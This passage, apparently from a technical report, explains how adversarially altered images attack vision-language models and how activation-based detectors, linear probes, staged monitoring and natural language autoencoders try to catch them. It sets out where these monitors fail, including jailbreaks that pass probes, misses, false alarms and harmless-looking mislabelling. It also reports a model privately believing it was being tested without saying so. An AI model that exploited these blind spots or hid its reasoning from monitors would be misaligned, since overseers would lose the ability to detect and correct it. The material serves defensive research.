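### Looking for an attack in the model's internal states

A detector can leave the image as it is and examine the numbers that the model calculates from it. NEARSIDE, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, built for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, does this with a single direction. The researchers started with pairs of inputs, each consisting of an ordinary photo and an altered version that made the model give a harmful answer. For every input, they recorded the list of numbers E at the last position in the language model's final layer. They then averaged the differences:

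D = (1/n) Σᵢ (Eᵢ,altered − Eᵢ,ordinary)

Features specific to one photo or request tend to cancel out in the average, leaving the direction in which the attacks usually push the model's state. For a new input, the detector calculates E·D/‖D‖, which is how far E extends along this direction. It flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold halfway between the averages for altered and ordinary training images.

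Across three test sets, NEARSIDE classified 83.1% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. Each check took 0.14 seconds on LLaVA, about 40 times faster than the best earlier method, which compared the model's answers across several versions of each image. A direction learned on one model worked to some extent on the other after a linear conversion, with accuracies from 64% to 97%.

The averages include a weak result on one LLaVA test set, where the detector caught only 43% of the altered images. With a different threshold it would have caught 87.6%, but the researchers found that threshold using the test data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

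False alarms would also be a problem where attacks are rare. On another LLaVA set, the detector caught 78.2% of the altered images, and 89.3% of the images it flagged were altered. Half the test inputs were attacks, so these figures imply that it flagged about 9.4% of the unaltered ones. If one image in 1,000 were altered, the detector would raise about 120 false alarms for each attack it caught.

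All of NEARSIDE's training attacks made the model give harmful answers, so the direction may reflect harmful behaviour more than tampering. If a photo of a tank is altered so that the model describes it as an ambulance, the answer is ordinary, and the model's state might not move along this direction.

If a collision is exact, a detector that works only from states after the encoder can't tell the altered photo from the genuine target picture, although it can flag both if the target is harmful. To detect the tampering, it needs the pixels, the encoder's earlier layers or some imperfection in the match. The earlier layers may be useful, because Islam and colleagues found that altered photos stayed close to their originals there and moved away mainly in the last layers. A detector could look for images whose early and late representations are inconsistent, but they didn't test such a detector.

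Attackers can also target detectors that read internal states, as the attention-based detector for altered audio showed.

### Monitors built on internal states

A more common detector is the linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual procedure. A developer collects labelled examples, records the model's activations a at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

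P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

is high for the examples that the monitor should catch. The model has already calculated a, so a probe adds very little work.

AI companies now use probes as a first check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, below a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to the research summary *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed systems in which a probe screens traffic and a language model examines suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes use all the model's layers and judge the input and output together, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and only the input. In Google DeepMind's tests on requests for help with hacking, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the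 time against every method tested.

Screening in stages saves money, but later stages can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. If a probe flags 90% of attacks and the reviewing model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%, which is fewer than either check would catch alone at those rates. These systems look for misuse or misaligned behaviour, so their results don't show how often they would catch an altered photo.

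A probe gives only a score for a question that someone chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. One language model, V, writes a description of an activation a, and a second, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the error

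‖a − R(V(a))‖²

Leaving important information out of a description makes accurate reconstruction harder, so training pushes V to include it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, V's descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. However, training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a misleading description could still score well if R learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

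Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. He argues that the need to monitor models' activations directly is becoming more urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers don't understand their limits well, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

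In an embedding collision, a readable description could show what the model took an image to be. If a dog photo had the embedding of a forbidden item, the description might include the item, and a reviewer with the photo would notice the mismatch. For the disguised tank, the description would probably be "ambulance", as in the agent's log.
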